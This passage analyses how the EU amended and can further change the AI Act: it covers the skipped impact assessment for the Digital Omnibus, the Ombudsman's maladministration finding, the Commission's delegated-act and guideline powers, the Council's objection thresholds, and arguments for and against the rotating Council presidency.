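Speed can reduce scrutiny of a proposal even before the Council receives it. The Commission normally first carries out an impact assessment, which compares the options and estimates their effects, but it did not do a full one for the Digital Omnibus. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* argues that the Commission presented the package as technical when it contained substantive changes "without a proper assessment of their potential impact".

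The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, has examined the same practice in three other cases: the first omnibus, on sustainability rules, the 2024 farm changes and a package on migrant smuggling. Six days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the shortcomings in these cases together amounted to maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) sets out the main problems:

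- The Commission's rules allow it to skip an assessment in urgent cases but do not define urgency, so almost anything could qualify.
- It kept poor records of who had asked for an exemption and why.
- For the sustainability omnibus, it gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 that all three cases had been urgent. It wrote that an impact assessment takes more than a year on average and that a public consultation normally runs for 12 weeks. It also argued that the Parliament and the Council should judge whether they have enough evidence, and that their progress on the three files showed they did.

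The point about time is fair. If the Commission had started a year-long study when it became clear that the AI standards were late, the August deadline would probably have passed before the study was finished. The second argument is weaker, because lawmakers facing a deadline may pass a law they would have liked to know more about. In the migration case, the Parliament commissioned its own substitute assessments.

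In April 2026 the Commission listed the grounds on which it would treat a proposal as urgent. They include legal deadlines, which would cover the AI part of the omnibus, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which the data part would probably have to rely on. Anjinho called the political ground too vague and closed the cases in June without being satisfied, saying that urgent law-making could become the norm in the EU.

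When the Commission skips an assessment, it has up to three months after the proposal to publish its evidence. The Council adopted the farm changes before that period ended. For the AI omnibus, the period would have ended on 19 February 2026, three weeks after officials began discussing Cyprus's first draft.

Without a prior study, the presidency has more work to do, and a small administration can hardly produce a study itself in six months. Germany wanted the cookie changes studied beforehand, but this did not happen. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the mandate would only require the Commission to report afterwards on whether the obligations are proportionate for smaller companies.

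### Changing the AI Act without a new law

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act needed a new law because they changed the dates in Article 113 and added bans to Article 5. The Commission can change other parts of the Act without one, including some that determine which models face the strictest duties.

The Commission's strongest tool is the delegated act, which amends or supplements the less essential parts of a law. Article 51(3) lets it change the 10^25 compute threshold for systemic risk, and Article 52(4) lets it update the criteria for designating models below that threshold. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold to 10^26, the figure in the Council's 2023 mandate that Spain gave up in the final talks. But it would have to justify the change by the state of the technology, and a developer or a government could challenge it in court.

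*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act, restates the limits on this power in Article 97. The Parliament or the Council can object within three months, extend that period by another three, or take the power away at any time. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes this at least three months before the end. That deadline falls in spring 2029, when Luxembourg is due to hold the presidency.

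The EU treaties require 20 of the 27 governments to support a Council objection, instead of the usual 15, because the Council would not be voting on a Commission proposal. Those governments must also represent 65% of the population. Any eight governments could therefore prevent an objection, even the eight smallest, which have only about 3% of the EU's people. This makes it easier for small states to protect a change that the Commission makes than to stop one.

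A presidency that supports a delegated act can simply let the objection period expire, but one that opposes it has to schedule a debate and find 20 votes. Other governments can still put the matter on the agenda.

The table sets out the routes that matter most for AI models and high-risk systems.

| Route | Articles | What it can change | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | 51(3), 52(4), 97 | Compute threshold; criteria for systemic risk | Object or revoke the power, with 20 votes in the Council |
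| Guidelines | 96 | The Commission's reading of terms and duties | Comment through the AI Board, which the Commission must involve |
| Harmonised standards | 40 | Technical ways to show compliance | Vote on the Commission's request to the standards bodies; object to a finished standard |
| Common specifications | 41 | Requirements that fill in for missing standards | Vote in a committee of national officials |
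| Code of practice | 56 | The main way for model developers to show compliance | Give an opinion through the AI Board |

Guidelines do not bind the courts, but companies follow them because the Commission enforces the rules on models. For example, its July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 operations, a figure that does not appear in the AI Act, as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose.

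In 2026 the governments gave up one of their controls over codes of practice. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could make a code generally valid across the EU only through an implementing act, on which national officials vote. The amended article drops that step. The Commission now assesses the code itself, "taking utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The stated reason for the change is the code's limited legal effect. The Commission still needs a committee vote to replace an inadequate code with binding rules.

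The rotating presidency chairs none of these committees, so the rules for the most capable models can change without much involvement from the country holding it. This route is not always faster than legislation, because the wait for objections to a delegated act can last six months, almost as long as the whole AI omnibus took.

### Whether rotation helps or harms

For changes that need a law, the main argument for rotation is that a government with only six months in the chair wants results to show for its term. Cyprus finished the AI omnibus a day before its term ended, and France negotiated the Digital Services Act with the Parliament in under 12 weeks.

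But a deadline does not guarantee that a presidency will find a majority. Belgium called off its vote on scanning messages ten days before its presidency ended, and Cyprus failed to get a mandate on the data omnibus in its last week. Rushing can also harm the work. Slovenia wanted a Council position on the AI Act by the end of 2021 but redrafted only seven of the Act's 85 articles.

A new chair can also abandon a failed draft without losing face. Portugal dropped Germany's ePrivacy text in its first week as chair and had a mandate five weeks later. The same freedom causes the stopping and starting that critics complain about, as when Denmark restored the detection orders that Poland had just removed. But Denmark dropped them again in the same term, so a government can give up its own failed draft if it has to, though rotation probably makes this easier.

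Van Gruisen's study of the trio system gives the critics some support, because it suggests that continuity speeds up decisions. But a shared programme is a much smaller change than a longer term.

Changing priorities mostly hurt files that few governments care about. Häge found that telecommunications is especially exposed to a change of chair, so a neglected digital file can easily be delayed by half a year. A file with strong support is safer because a majority of governments can pressure the chair. Lithuania will become the fourth chair to handle the data omnibus in January, and nobody expects it to abandon the file.

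Supporters also say that rotation makes every government learn how EU laws are made and study the files closely. This is true for the officials involved, but many will have moved on before their country's next turn. If the EU grew to 35 members, the wait would be seventeen and a half years. Governments also differ in how well they are organised, which Cross and Vaznonytė found to matter. A country's size is a poor guide to how well organised its government is. Slovenia got two large platform laws through the Council in one term, while Germany could not settle ePrivacy.

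Governments have already decided against a rotating chair for the AI Board, which has to follow one subject over many years, and will elect a chair for a two-year term.

### Proposals to reform the rotation

Governments could change much of the system without a new treaty. The EU treaties require "equal rotation" for every ministers' meeting except foreign affairs, but national leaders can set the length of terms by qualified majority.

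Larger reforms have mostly produced compromises. In 2003 the convention that drafted a constitution for the EU proposed terms of at least a year. Governments preferred groups of three countries sharing 18 months, and that arrangement survived after French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution. The Lisbon Treaty took the leaders' summits and the foreign ministers' meetings away from the rotating chair and left it the rest. In 2023 a group of experts appointed by the French and German governments suggested groups of five countries sharing two and a half years. Governments have not taken up the idea.

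In June 2023 the European Parliament questioned whether Hungary could credibly hold the presidency, given its disputes with the EU over the rule of law, and asked the Council for a solution. Hungary took over on schedule a year later. In 2026 academics asked Ireland to step back from digital files, also without success.

With longer terms, each country would hold the presidency less often. If terms lasted one year, each of the 27 members would have a turn only once every 27 years. Small states would have a strong reason to refuse, because the presidency gives them more influence over the timetable than they have at any other time.

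The three countries in a trio could share the work without any of them losing its turn as president. The leaders' decision of 2009 already allows them to agree on other arrangements among themselves, so one of them could chair the telecommunications working party for all 18 months. The AI Act would then have had three chairs at working-party level instead of seven. No trio has done this for a major digital law. A government would have to give up the chair on a subject that voters notice, and most governments want to keep those files.
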